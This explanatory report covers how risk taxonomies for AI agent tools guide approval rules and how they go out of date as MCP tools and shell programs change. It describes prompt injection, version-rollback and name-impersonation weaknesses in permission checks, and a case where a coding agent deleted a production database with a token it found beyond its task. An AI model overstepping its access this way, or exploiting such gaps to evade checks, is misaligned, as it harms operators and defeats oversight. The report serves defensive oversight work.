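# Keeping risk classifications of AI agent tools current as the tools change

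## What is an action taxonomy, and how does oversight use it?

An action taxonomy is a set of risk categories for the things an AI agent can do, and a record of which of the agent's tools belongs in which category. People who run agents use it to decide which actions the agent may take unattended, which need a person's approval and which the software should block. Under a simple taxonomy, an agent might be free to read files, need approval to send an email, and be blocked from deleting a database. The taxonomy is hard to keep current because tools change names, gain functions and grow in number, and a tool may stop fitting the category it was first given.

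### Agents, tools and hosts

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use while it works on a task. The agent plans a step, acts, looks at the result and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. A tool is a function or command that the agent can call to read from or act on something outside the model. Without tools, an agent asked to file travel expenses could read the receipts but not submit the claim.

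Some tools do one narrow thing, such as looking up the weather, while others can do many things. Coding agents usually have a shell tool, which lets them run almost any program on the machine by sending text to its command line. One such program is `git`, which programmers use to keep versions of their code. The word after `git`, called the subcommand, determines what it does. For example, `git log` shows a project's history and `git push` sends code to another machine, so allowing `git` without restricting the subcommand allows both.

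Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, either on the user's own machine or as a remote service. The host is the application that runs the agent, for example Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Inside the host, a component called a client handles the conversation with each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The protocol came out in November 2024, and by February 2026 there were 177,436 distinct tools on 19,388 public servers, by the count of Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*

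### One tool call, from definition to decision

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, uses a weather service as its example. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server sends a tool definition containing a name (`get_weather`), a plain-language description, and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts (here, a city name or zip code). A definition may also carry annotations, which are risk labels such as "read-only" that the tool's author attaches. Hosts must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The list of tools can change, and a server can notify clients when it does.

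The host then shows the definitions to the model. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` and fills in the location. A taxonomy takes effect at this point, before anything has happened outside the host. The host has the tool's name, its definition and the call's arguments, and must allow the call, ask a person, or block it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes that decision by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first rule that matches applies, even if another rule is more specific. A rule that denies every command of `aws`, the program for Amazon's cloud, therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. Claude Code enforces the rules itself, outside the model, so instructions in a prompt can influence what the agent attempts but can't change what it may do. When a rule requires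 asking, the person sees the proposed action and can approve or refuse it, and can often save an approval for next time.

If the answer is yes, the client sends the call, the server runs the tool, and the result (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back to the model. With a remote server, the host never sees the code that ran, only what the server published beforehand and what it returned.

### The three parts of a taxonomy

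A taxonomy in use has three parts: the categories themselves (the category scheme), a record of which tool or call belongs in which category (the assignment), and a rule for each category. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation had three categories, with read-only tools needing no approval and shell commands and file modifications requiring it. A saved approval for a shell command applied permanently to that command in that project, while a saved approval for file changes expired at the end of the session.

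Here is an invented taxonomy for an agent with five tools.

| Tool | What it does | Category | Rule |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `read_file` | Reads a file in the project folder | Read | Allow |
| `search_web` | Sends a query to a search engine and returns web pages | Read | Allow |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address | Send | Ask |
| `run_shell` | Runs a line of text as a command | Execute | Ask |
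| `create_repository` | Creates a private code repository in the company's account | Write | Allow |

The scheme also has a "destroy" category with the rule "block", but no tools are in it yet. The empty category is a little misleading, because `run_shell` can delete files as well as list them. Putting the whole tool in one category is a stopgap, and hosts can do better by classifying individual calls. Claude Code, for example, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without prompting the user. The set includes the file-search command `find`, but Claude Code still prompts the user when `find` is called with the `-delete` option.

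Each part can go out of date while the others stay sound. Suppose a developer adds an option to `create_repository` that makes the new repository public. The tool's assignment to "write" is now wrong because the tool can publish the company's code, but the category and its rule still make sense.

A category scheme can become outdated even if the tools don't change. MCP's annotations began with four risk labels, and within about a year developers had filed five proposals to add to them. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, this was partly because people better understood where the risk in agents' work lies.

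Rules for reviewing actions can also become outdated, even when the tools stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users about each action by default on most Claude Code plans and had an automatic classifier review actions instead (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The shell commands had not changed, so a maintainer who only watches for new tools would have had no reason to revisit the classification scheme or the rules.

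### The CAISI and NIST taxonomies

The most substantial public attempt to agree on categories came from the US government. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reported the results that August and noted that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. Participants proposed seven ways to organise one. The right-hand column below applies each to `send_email` from the invented example.

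| Approach | What it asks | For `send_email` |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Functionality | What action does the tool make possible? | Sending a message |
| Access patterns | Can it reach external resources? Can it write? | Yes to both |
| Risk | How severe is the possible harm? Do effects linger, and can anyone reverse them? | Depends on recipient and content; hard to reverse |
| Reliability | Can a given model use it consistently? Is the tool itself reliable? | Needs testing with that model |
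| Modality | In what form does the agent use it? | Text |
| Monitoring | How well can someone observe its effects? | Well, if the mail system keeps logs |
| Autonomy | How far can the agent use it at its own discretion? | Depends on the host's settings |

NIST worked two of these up into tables. One sorts tools by function, under three purposes.

| Purpose | Types of tool, with some of NIST's examples |
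| :--- | :--- |
| Perception: how a model perceives its environment | Sensors (internal databases, internet search, voice) |
| Reasoning: how it reasons beyond its ordinary output | Planning (task decomposition); analysis (calculators, simulations); resource management (memory) |
| Action: how it directly affects the environment | Authentication (logins, wallets); computer use; running code (code execution, file operations); software extensions (calendars, social media); physical extensions (robotic arms); human interaction (phone calls); agent interaction (sub-agents) |

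Four of the five example tools are easy to classify. `search_web` is perception, and `send_email`, `run_shell` and `create_repository` are action. `read_file` is harder because NIST lists file operations under running code, which is action, but reading a file changes nothing. Two careful people could easily classify it differently. "Action" is also too broad to base a rule on by itself, because the rule would treat emailing a customer and creating a private repository alike.

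The other table crosses what the tool may write with how far the operator can trust the environment. Its cells contain example systems.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Trusted | Answering from a document collection | Using one application's interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

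This table separates `read_file` from `search_web`, which the invented taxonomy groups together as "read". A web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the agent to find (prompt injection), which is much less likely in a file from a trusted project. The position of `run_shell` depends on where it runs. The same tool belongs in the top right cell in a trusted repository, and in the cell below on a machine with open access to the internet.

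That is largely why the workshop didn't settle on one scheme. Several of the approaches need information from outside the tool, since risk depends on deployment conditions, and access and autonomy can depend on how the tool is implemented. Each approach had strengths and weaknesses, and some participants thought combining several was the promising direction. NIST advised organisations to build taxonomies for their own needs and expected the approaches to inform one another. For example, a scheme for monitoring might draw on one for risk, which might in turn draw on one for function or access.

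A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol blog cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of abilities: reading private data, taking in untrusted content and communicating with the outside. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because an attacker can plant text instructing it to fetch the data and send it. Together, `read_file`, `search_web` and `send_email` provide these abilities, so the combination would be dangerous even if each tool had a defensible label.

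### What oversight does with the categories

The most direct use of an action taxonomy is to decide which agent actions need a person's approval. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on securing agents. They advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have designers or operators, never the agent, decide which ones need approval. Their examples of actions where an error could have serious consequences include system resets and the deletion of critical records. The agencies also recommend keeping a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions, and warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents access to commands nobody meant them to have.

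Under the same guidance, organisations should log tool use in a form people can read. Categories make these logs much easier to search, since an auditor can pull out every "send" from the past week and skip the thousands of reads. Developers also analyse tool use across many customers. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. These figures are Claude's estimates, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying calls by hand.

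Categories also give incident reports a shared vocabulary, which was one of NIST's purposes. If reports from different companies name the kind of tool involved, someone can count how often agents delete data by mistake, whatever each company calls its delete function. Governments can use the same categories to track which tools developers publish, as Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, did with the perception, reasoning and action scheme.

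### What a wrong label costs

When a label is too lenient, a harmful action runs and nobody gets the chance to stop it. PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software, lost its production database this way in April 2026. A coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to delete a storage volume, and did so with an access token it found elsewhere in the company's data. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created the token only for adding and removing web domains. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports, from the chief executive's account, that such tokens had broad permissions and that the cloud provider let a single call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and the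 outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The misleading label here was on a credential rather than a tool, but the mistake is the same. People thought the token was for domains, but it could destroy the database.

A label that is too strict wastes users' time and, less obviously, wears down their attention. If `read_file` had the rule "ask", the agent's user might face a hundred harmless prompts before a dangerous one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for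 replacing these prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so people guarding their own database may well do better. But that wouldn't explain the decline within the study, where everyone worked under the same conditions.

Users also switch off constant prompts, and an overly strict label then has much the same effect as a lenient one. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

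## How do tools change, and which changes make a risk label wrong?

Tools on public MCP servers change often. In one large sample, developers had altered or withdrawn more than half of the original tools by each server's latest version. Many of those changes only affected wording, and neither of the two main studies of the subject measured how many made a risk label wrong. Whether a change makes a label wrong depends on what changed, as does the host's chance of noticing it. Changes are hardest to catch when a tool keeps its name and definition but starts doing something else.

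### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 515 servers, 9,273 versions and 6,436 tools from npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated 22.1%. Later versions also tended to have more tools, more arguments and longer descriptions.

These percentages compare first and latest versions, however far apart those are, so they don't give a monthly rate. But MCP was less than two years old at the time of the study, so all of these changes happened in under two years. The sample also leaves out nearly two thirds of the 1,461 downloaded packages because the researchers couldn't get them to run. The remaining servers may be better maintained, and so updated more often, than those left out.

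"Modified" includes new wording as well as new functions. Among the npm packages, the most common changes were a rewritten tool description and an added tool. On Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers for remote use, developers more often rewrote an argument's description or added an optional argument.

New wording can change how an agent uses a tool, even though it doesn't extend what the tool can do. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. At first the agent searched for all trains between the two cities. A new argument description then pointed it to a separate tool for looking up station codes, and the agent searched only between two particular stations. Its score fell from full marks to 5 out of 10. The ticket tool's risk label would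 still have been correct, but any rule based on the agent's usual calls would have been out of date.

The researchers also tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery every week for three months. The share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to deployments that failed as the software changed, though the error codes they recorded could also come from servers that nobody maintains any more. When a server shuts down for good, its labels remain in the taxonomy. They do little harm, but they make the record longer and harder to check.

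Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, covered far more servers in less detail. The study examined the whole public MCP registry, where developers publish servers and hosts look them up, as of August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared successive versions of these servers using their registry entries, which record the server's description, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote services.

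| Finding | Share of the 8,900 servers |
| :--- | :--- |
| Changed at least one of the recorded fields | 51.1% |
| Made at least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewrote the description | 36.4% |
| Withdrew a package or remote address | 15.7% |
| Moved a remote service to another internet domain or machine under the same name | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent when every identifier stays the same but the description or the destination changes. About nine in ten of the servers in the 40.6% group had rewritten their description. Kraishan counted every rewrite as silent, whether it corrected a spelling mistake or announced a new function, so the 40.6% is not the share of servers that silently became riskier.

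The registry's 72,606 version records also contain no tool definitions, so a developer could add a delete option to every tool on a server without changing any field that Kraishan could compare. Therefore, 51.1% is probably too low as a measure of how much servers change.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Many of these changes were probably corrections to a release the developer had just put out. Even so, someone who reviews a server on its release day may be reviewing a version that the developer replaces later that day.

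Kraishan also scanned the servers' code for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real, and the study can't show that silent changes cause weaknesses or the reverse. Kraishan interprets both as signs of a loosely run project. If so, frequent unexplained changes are an easily checked reason to look at a server more closely.

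Liu and colleagues looked at tool definitions but didn't classify the changes by risk, and Kraishan had no tool definitions to look at. There is also no research on how descriptions become outdated. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) assessed the quality of MCP descriptions at a single point in time, so it could not detect which ones had been accurate until someone updated the code.

### Nine kinds of change

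The table below sorts changes by how they affect a tool's risk label. The last column assumes that the host keeps a copy of each tool definition and compares it with the current one. A host that keeps no copy will detect far fewer changes.

| Change | Effect on the label | Can the host detect it? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| New tool | There is no label yet | Yes, in the tool list |
| Rename | The risk is the same, but the label belongs to the old name | Yes, though it looks like one removal and one addition |
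| Removal | The label has nothing to apply to | Yes |
| Merged tools | Wrong if the old tools had different labels | Yes, but the list doesn't show which tools went into the new one |
| New argument | Wrong if the argument extends what the tool can reach or do | Yes, in the input schema |
| Changed default | Wrong for calls that omit the argument | Only if the definition states the default |
| Changed behaviour behind the same definition | Can be wrong for any call | No |
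| Changed operator | The category may still fit, but someone else runs the tool and receives the data | Only if the address or the publisher's name changes |
| Changed surroundings | Wrong if the tool can now reach more data or systems | Partly: the host has a list of the agent's other tools, but often no record of what an account may do |

A new tool is the easiest change to spot. GitHub, which stores code for software developers, runs an MCP server that lets agents work on that code. In January, GitHub (2026) announced a tool called `get_copilot_job_status`, which checks the progress of its coding agent, Copilot. A host that compares the new tool list with its taxonomy will find that the taxonomy has no entry under that name.

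Renaming a tool doesn't change its risk, but it can separate the tool from its risk label. GitHub (2026) promises in the documentation for version 1.4.0 of its server to keep old names working as aliases. A bug report from GitLab, another code-hosting company, shows that aliases can still fail. GitLab's *MCP server* describes renaming `gitlab_search` to `search`. Calls under the old name still worked, but the list of available tools contained only the new name. When GitLab's software assembled an agent's tools, it checked the names saved for that agent against the list, didn't find `gitlab_search`, and dropped the tool without a warning. The agent only lost an ability, but if the old name had been in a rule that blocks a tool, the same mismatch could have lifted the block.

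Mergers are more troublesome because one label may then have to cover operations with different risks. GitHub (2025) combined four tools for reviewing code changes into one, `pull_request_review_write`, with an argument called `method` that selects the operation. Before the merger, a host could block `delete_pending_pull_request_review` and allow the rest. Now a single label covers creating, submitting and deleting a review, unless the host also checks `method`. The same release merged four other tools into `issue_read`, but one label still fits them because all four only read.

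GitHub made these mergers to give models fewer tools to choose from, and other developers have the same incentive. Once a tool has a `method` argument, developers can add functions to it without adding a new tool name. By version 1.4.0, the review tool had two more methods, for resolving and reopening discussion threads, but its description still listed only "create, submit, delete". Neither method is very risky, but anyone who had approved the whole tool had also approved them.

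A new optional argument is easy to overlook because every old call keeps working. GitHub's January update added an argument to `assign_copilot_to_issue` that sets which branch of the code Copilot starts from. The tool doesn't need a new label, since Copilot was already writing to the same repository. It would need one if the argument instead let callers add a new recipient or an outside web address. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found updates in real servers that widened a tool's authority while leaving all old calls valid, though its pilot study doesn't estimate how common they are.

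### The argument that isn't there

GitHub's `create_repository` tool has an optional argument called `private`. Until June 2026, a call that left it out created a public repository, and the tool's definition didn't state this default. *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) made private the default because agents could otherwise expose source code and its history by accident. The new default applies from version 1.4.0, and the definition now states it.

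The upgrade made the tool safer. But Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a way for it to go wrong:

1. The host fetches the tool's definition from a server running version 1.4.0 and shows it to the model.
2. The model wants a private repository. The definition makes that the default, so the model sends only a name.
3. The host holds the call while a person decides, and the person approves it.
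4. In the meantime, the operator puts the server back to version 1.3.0.
5. The old version receives the call, finds no `private` argument, and creates a public repository.

Kim and Kang ran the same call against two unmodified versions of GitHub's server software. The call was valid in both, but it produced a request for a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. They recorded the requests instead of sending them, so they published nothing.

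An old version can plausibly return, because operators often run several copies of a server and update them one at a time, and they withdraw updates that cause trouble. Kim and Kang tested both situations. When two old copies and two new ones shared the traffic, every call that the model wrote for the new version but that reached an old copy requested a public repository. When they rolled back all the copies while calls were waiting, all the waiting calls did the same.

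They also tested whether a commercial agent would let this happen, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a made-up tool. While a call waited for approval, the tool's default recipient changed and the server sent a notice that its tools had changed. Codex kept the arguments the model had written under the old definition, and all 12 calls held this way took effect under the new default. Approval is meant as a safeguard, but waiting for it leaves more time for the tool to change.

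A taxonomy can't easily classify a `create_repository` call that gives only a name, because the call has no `private` value. Suppose a host allows the tool unless `private` is false. The call passes that rule under both versions of the tool, but under one of them it publishes the company's code. Allowing the tool only when `private` is true would be safer, because Kim and Kang found that calls with that explicit value stayed private in both versions.

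That remedy requires the old version to support the argument, and it doesn't always. One test release of Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud added an option that controls whether a new database is open to the public network, with "closed" as the default. The release before it had no working option and always left the database open. If a model wrote a call for the newer release and relied on the default, the older release would create an open database. Even stating "closed" explicitly might not prevent this.

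### When the definition stays the same

In the GitHub and Azure cases, the definitions changed along with the defaults, so a host that compared the old and new definitions would have seen a difference. Kim and Kang also describe releases where the relevant definitions did not change.

One case involves the MCP project's own reference server for `git`. In version 2025.11.25, its `git_diff` tool could cause a file to be written, although its purpose, comparing versions of code, sounds read-only. This happened when the tool passed an argument on to `git` as an option. Version 2025.12.18 rejects the same argument. The other case involves DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases. In version 0.22.2, a call could change the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. Kim and Kang repeated the `git` comparison three times and the DBHub one five times, and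 got the same result each time.

Both updates fixed security holes, so the label "read" had been wrong until the update. A maintainer who had frozen the old version to keep the label valid would have kept the hole. Comparing definitions would not have helped either. A maintainer could have learned about the holes by following the security advisories the projects published.

A tool can also return different data because its surroundings changed. Kim and Kang had a model request the task list from a server for OpenClaw, which is agent software. The session had no tasks. After a reconnection, the same call reached a different session and returned the task stored there. "Read" was still the right category, but the agent was now reading something that nobody had meant to show it. More ordinary changes, such as an administrator widening the permissions of the account that a tool uses, have the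 same effect. Adding a second tool can also raise the risk if the two are dangerous together.

A change of operator is harder to judge. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 servers that moved to a new address did so in routine migrations. But the registry entry looks the same whether the developer has switched cloud providers or someone else has taken over the name. A host that stores the old address can at least detect the move, but it may have nothing to detect if a company sells its server and the buyer keeps the address.

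None of this shows how often a tool's behaviour changes while its definition stays the same. Kim and Kang examined 32 releases, but they chose them from around known changes, so their cases show only that such changes happen.

### Changes to the example taxonomy

The invented agent from the previous section has five tools. Here is one plausible change to each. The first four changes are invented, and the last applies GitHub's real default to the example.

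| Tool | Category and rule | What changes | What it means for the label | Can the host tell? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `read_file` | Read, allow | An update lets it follow shortcuts out of the project folder | It still only reads, but it can now read private files elsewhere | No, if the definition is the same |
| `search_web` | Read, allow | The operator sells the service, and the address stays the same | It still only reads, but another company receives the queries | No |
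| `send_email` | Send, ask | It gains an optional argument for attachments | It still sends, but the person approving needs to see the file | Yes, in the input schema |
| `run_shell` | Execute, ask | An administrator installs a program that controls the company's cloud account | It still executes commands, but those can now delete servers | Not from the tool's definition |
| `create_repository` | Write, allow | The server goes back from version 1.4.0 to 1.3.0 | A call without `private` now publishes code | Yes, if it fetches the definition again before sending the call |

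Only `create_repository` ends up in the wrong category. The other four tools are still in the right categories, so a maintainer who checked only the categories would pass them all. But the reasoning behind the rules is out of date. Letting `read_file` run unattended was sensible while it could reach only the project folder, and someone needs to make that decision again.

### Command-line programs

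The capabilities of `run_shell` also depend on every program on the machine, and those programs change too. There is much less evidence on how they change than there is for MCP. It consists mainly of counts for individual programs and includes nothing like the version histories that Liu and colleagues or Kraishan compared.

Option counts suggest steady growth. The command `find` had 14 options in 1979 and 82 by 2015. The data-transfer program `curl` had reached 230 options and had long been gaining more than ten a year, according to its maintainer's post *The command line options we deserve*. Programs for controlling cloud services are far larger. *Generating Examples From CLI Usage* (2022) put Microsoft's Azure command-line program at more than 3,600 commands with an average of ten parameters each, or some 36,000 parameters to classify. That total doesn't show how many parameters change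 in a year.

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, separates changes to a program's interface from changes to its behaviour. One of its behavioural examples comes from npm's command-line program, where the default for a setting called `depthToPrint` changed from undefined to zero. Judging by its name, the setting only affects how much the program prints, so the change is much less risky than one involving a public repository. But in both cases, a command that leaves the setting out can behave differently after the default changes, even though its text stays the same.

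A host gets less information about these programs than about MCP tools. No server sends it a definition of `curl` or a notice that `curl` has changed. It receives only a command to run, and a routine system update may have replaced the program. The host could record the version number of each installed program and flag any that change, but someone would still have to find out what the new version does.

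## What goes wrong when tools are classified by name?

Classifying tools by name is fast, takes few resources and is easy to check. In the best-documented test, it did more than any other single check to catch dangerous commands. It goes wrong when a tool is renamed, when one action has many names, when one name covers many actions, and when two servers use the same name for different tools. People can also copy a trusted name on purpose. A host can check who published a tool and whether its definition has changed, but neither check shows that the tool is safe.

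### Lists, patterns and first words

The simplest way to classify tools is to list them by exact name. Someone records `read_file` as "read" and `send_email` as "send", and the host looks up the name whenever the agent calls a tool. Several popular hosts work this way. In a September 2026 survey, *SchemaCaps* found that Claude Code matches its rules against tool names and that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps its list of allowed tools by name. Microsoft's VS Code editor ties each saved approval to an identifier that it derives from the tool's name.

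Name patterns let a list cover tools that nobody has entered yet. A maintainer might classify tools whose names start with `get` or `list` as read-only, and those starting with `delete` or `remove` as destructive. This saves work when a server adds tools, but it depends on developers choosing names that match what the tools do. The `git_diff` tool from the previous section sounds read-only but could cause a file to be written. Patterns on argument names have the same weakness. The labeller in *SchemaCaps* had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of at most 0.60, so a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed at least 40% of the risky arguments.

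A checker can look up a shell command's first word, which is normally the program's name. The rest of the line may change what the program does, so most such checkers add further rules.

### CARE, a worked example

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a checker that examines each shell command an agent writes before the command runs. They released the checker in July 2026 with its scores and weights, so readers can follow a decision from start to finish. Its dictionary sorts about 250 command words into nine risk classes, and any word not in the dictionary gets a fallback score.

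| Class | Base score | Examples |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `find` |
| Write local files | 0.15 | `cp`, `mkdir` |
| Fetch or transfer over a network | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
| Run other code | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
| Write to sensitive places | 0.70 | Writes to system folders |
| Change privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Set something to keep running | 0.80 | `crontab`, `systemctl` |
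| Exhaust the machine's resources | 0.85 | Endless output |
| Destroy | 1.00 | `mkfs`, `shred` |
| Unknown word | 0.35 | Anything not in the dictionary |

Seven extra sets of rules cover programs that can do several things. For example, `find` normally counts as read-only, but its score rises if the command uses it to launch another program. The score for `docker`, which runs software in isolated containers, rises if the command gives the container full privileges on the machine.

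CARE combines the word score with three others. One covers the files and folders the command touches, another covers matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, and the last covers the command's structure, such as one command nested inside another. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

total = 0.3 × word + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command if its total is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more. For totals in between, CARE blocks the command if certain strong warning signs are present and otherwise passes it to a language model for a decision.

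One of the published examples uses `rsync` to copy a folder to another machine. The word score is 0.40, and the command matches a pattern for transfers between machines, which scores 0.75. The path and structure scores are zero. The weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block. The language model judged the command safe, and the copy went ahead.

A program that nobody has added to the dictionary gets a word score of 0.35, which contributes 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the total. That is below 0.15, so the command runs unless another check finds something.

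### How well CARE worked

The main test used 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from two public collections of simulated attacks, and most of the safe ones from a collection of ordinary commands. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tuned the weights on a separate set of 1,313 commands and kept close variants of a command from appearing in both sets.

| Method | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time per command |
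| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.2% | 45.9 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE's language model decided only 23 of the 549 cases. It allowed three safe `rsync` commands that the fixed rules would have blocked, and confirmed the block on the other 20.

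The word lookup was the most useful of the fixed checks. Removing it alone cut the share of dangerous commands blocked from 75.9% to 42.3%, while removing only the path check, the next most useful, cut it to 52.7%. So the first word of a command is good evidence of its risk, though not enough by itself.

The gaps in the dictionary probably explain many of the misses. The researchers also tried lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10. At that setting, an unknown word or a network program such as `curl`, which adds 0.12 to the score, is enough to stop a command from running automatically. The share of dangerous commands blocked rose to 96.8%, but the share of safe commands blocked rose to 23.1%. Doubling the weight of the word score also lifts unknown words and network programs over the threshold, and it gave the same two percentages. To avoid both missing dangerous commands and blocking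 more safe ones, a maintainer has to keep adding words to the dictionary.

CARE did worse in a test that used misuses of 69 ordinary programs the researchers had set aside when they wrote the pattern rules. The published scores imply that it blocked 41 of them. Across that test and two others, CARE also blocked between 8% and 13% of safe commands, partly because the researchers had included harmless commands that look dangerous.

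Another test used 600 commands that an AI agent wrote when told to carry out attacks. With no checker, 74.8% ran successfully in a sealed test environment. CARE cut that to 52.5%, and CARE without its language model cut it to 37.3%. The language model had released commands that the fixed rules would have stopped. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the same model had written the attacks.

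Dangerous commands are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the main test, where they made up 40% of commands. If 1 in 100 commands were dangerous, the researchers estimate that in every 10,000 commands CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones. None of the tests followed CARE over time as people installed and updated programs, so they don't show how quickly a 250-word dictionary goes out of date.

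### Four ways a name misleads

As with GitLab's search tool, a rename can leave a rule with no tool to apply to. The effect depends on how the host treats unlisted tools. If a developer renames the invented agent's `send_email` to `email_send`, little changes when the host asks before running unlisted tools, but if the host runs them without asking, the agent can now send email unattended.

A name can also remain in use after its tool is gone. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, removed servers from four popular hosts and then resumed earlier conversations. The models sometimes picked a removed tool because its name was still in the conversation. None of the hosts checked that the tool still existed before trying to call it, and the calls failed.

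Tools with different names can also have the same effect. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, drew on a collection of 367,174 tools from five registries and found 288 distinct entries for tools that send email. Of these, 169 were named `send_email`. A rule for that name would miss the other 119, which had at least 65 different names. A rule that required the exact spelling would miss even more, because the researchers counted spellings such as `sendEmail` and `send-email` as the same name. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found a similar problem with shell commands. Most of the 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands they examined were incomplete because many commands can have the same effect.

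One name can also cover many effects, as with `git`, `run_shell` and GitHub's merged `pull_request_review_write`. CARE's extra rules for programs such as `find` and `docker` are a reasonable answer, but someone had to know what each program could do before writing them. Someone also has to revise a program's rule whenever it gains a new function under the same name.

The same name can mean different things on different servers. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may have two tools called `send_email`. The 169 tools of that name in Li and colleagues' collection accepted 78 different sets of arguments. Many of these sets differ only in wording, such as `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in another. But some tools accept CC recipients and others don't, which matters to anyone writing a rule about where email may go.

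Names overlap just as often among agent skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to an agent. *Agent Skills* (2026) found that 46.3% of listings in one marketplace shared a name with another listing, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

### When someone copies a name on purpose

People tend to treat a familiar tool name as evidence of who made the tool, and imitators can exploit this. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) points out that MCP does not require a tool's name to be linked to a verified publisher. A rule that allows `send_email` could therefore also allow a tool of the same name from an unknown publisher.

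Anbiaee and colleagues gave five language models a genuine tool and an impostor, and repeated each test 50 times per model. When the impostor copied only the genuine tool's name, one model chose it once and the other four never did. Closer imitations misled most of the models far more often, although Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use. These figures measure the models' choice of tool, but a host that applies its rules by name alone would treat both tools the same, whichever one the model chose.

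It's harder to say how common imitation is. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025. On one of them, npm, they found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in a standard prefix or suffix such as `-mcp`. In about 329 of those groups (80.6%), different developers maintained the packages. That is an upper limit on this kind of imitation in the sample, and probably far above the true number, because people who independently connect the same service to MCP will naturally choose similar names. The larger 2026 collection doesn't show how common imitation is either, because Li and colleagues used it to study how models choose between similar tools.

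*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) suggests less copying. Among 2,766 tools on 195 working servers, no two tools by different authors had nearly identical descriptions. The servers were drawn at random, so popular ones didn't dominate the sample. But the registry had more than 24,000 servers, and a sample of 195 would seldom contain both an original and its copy.

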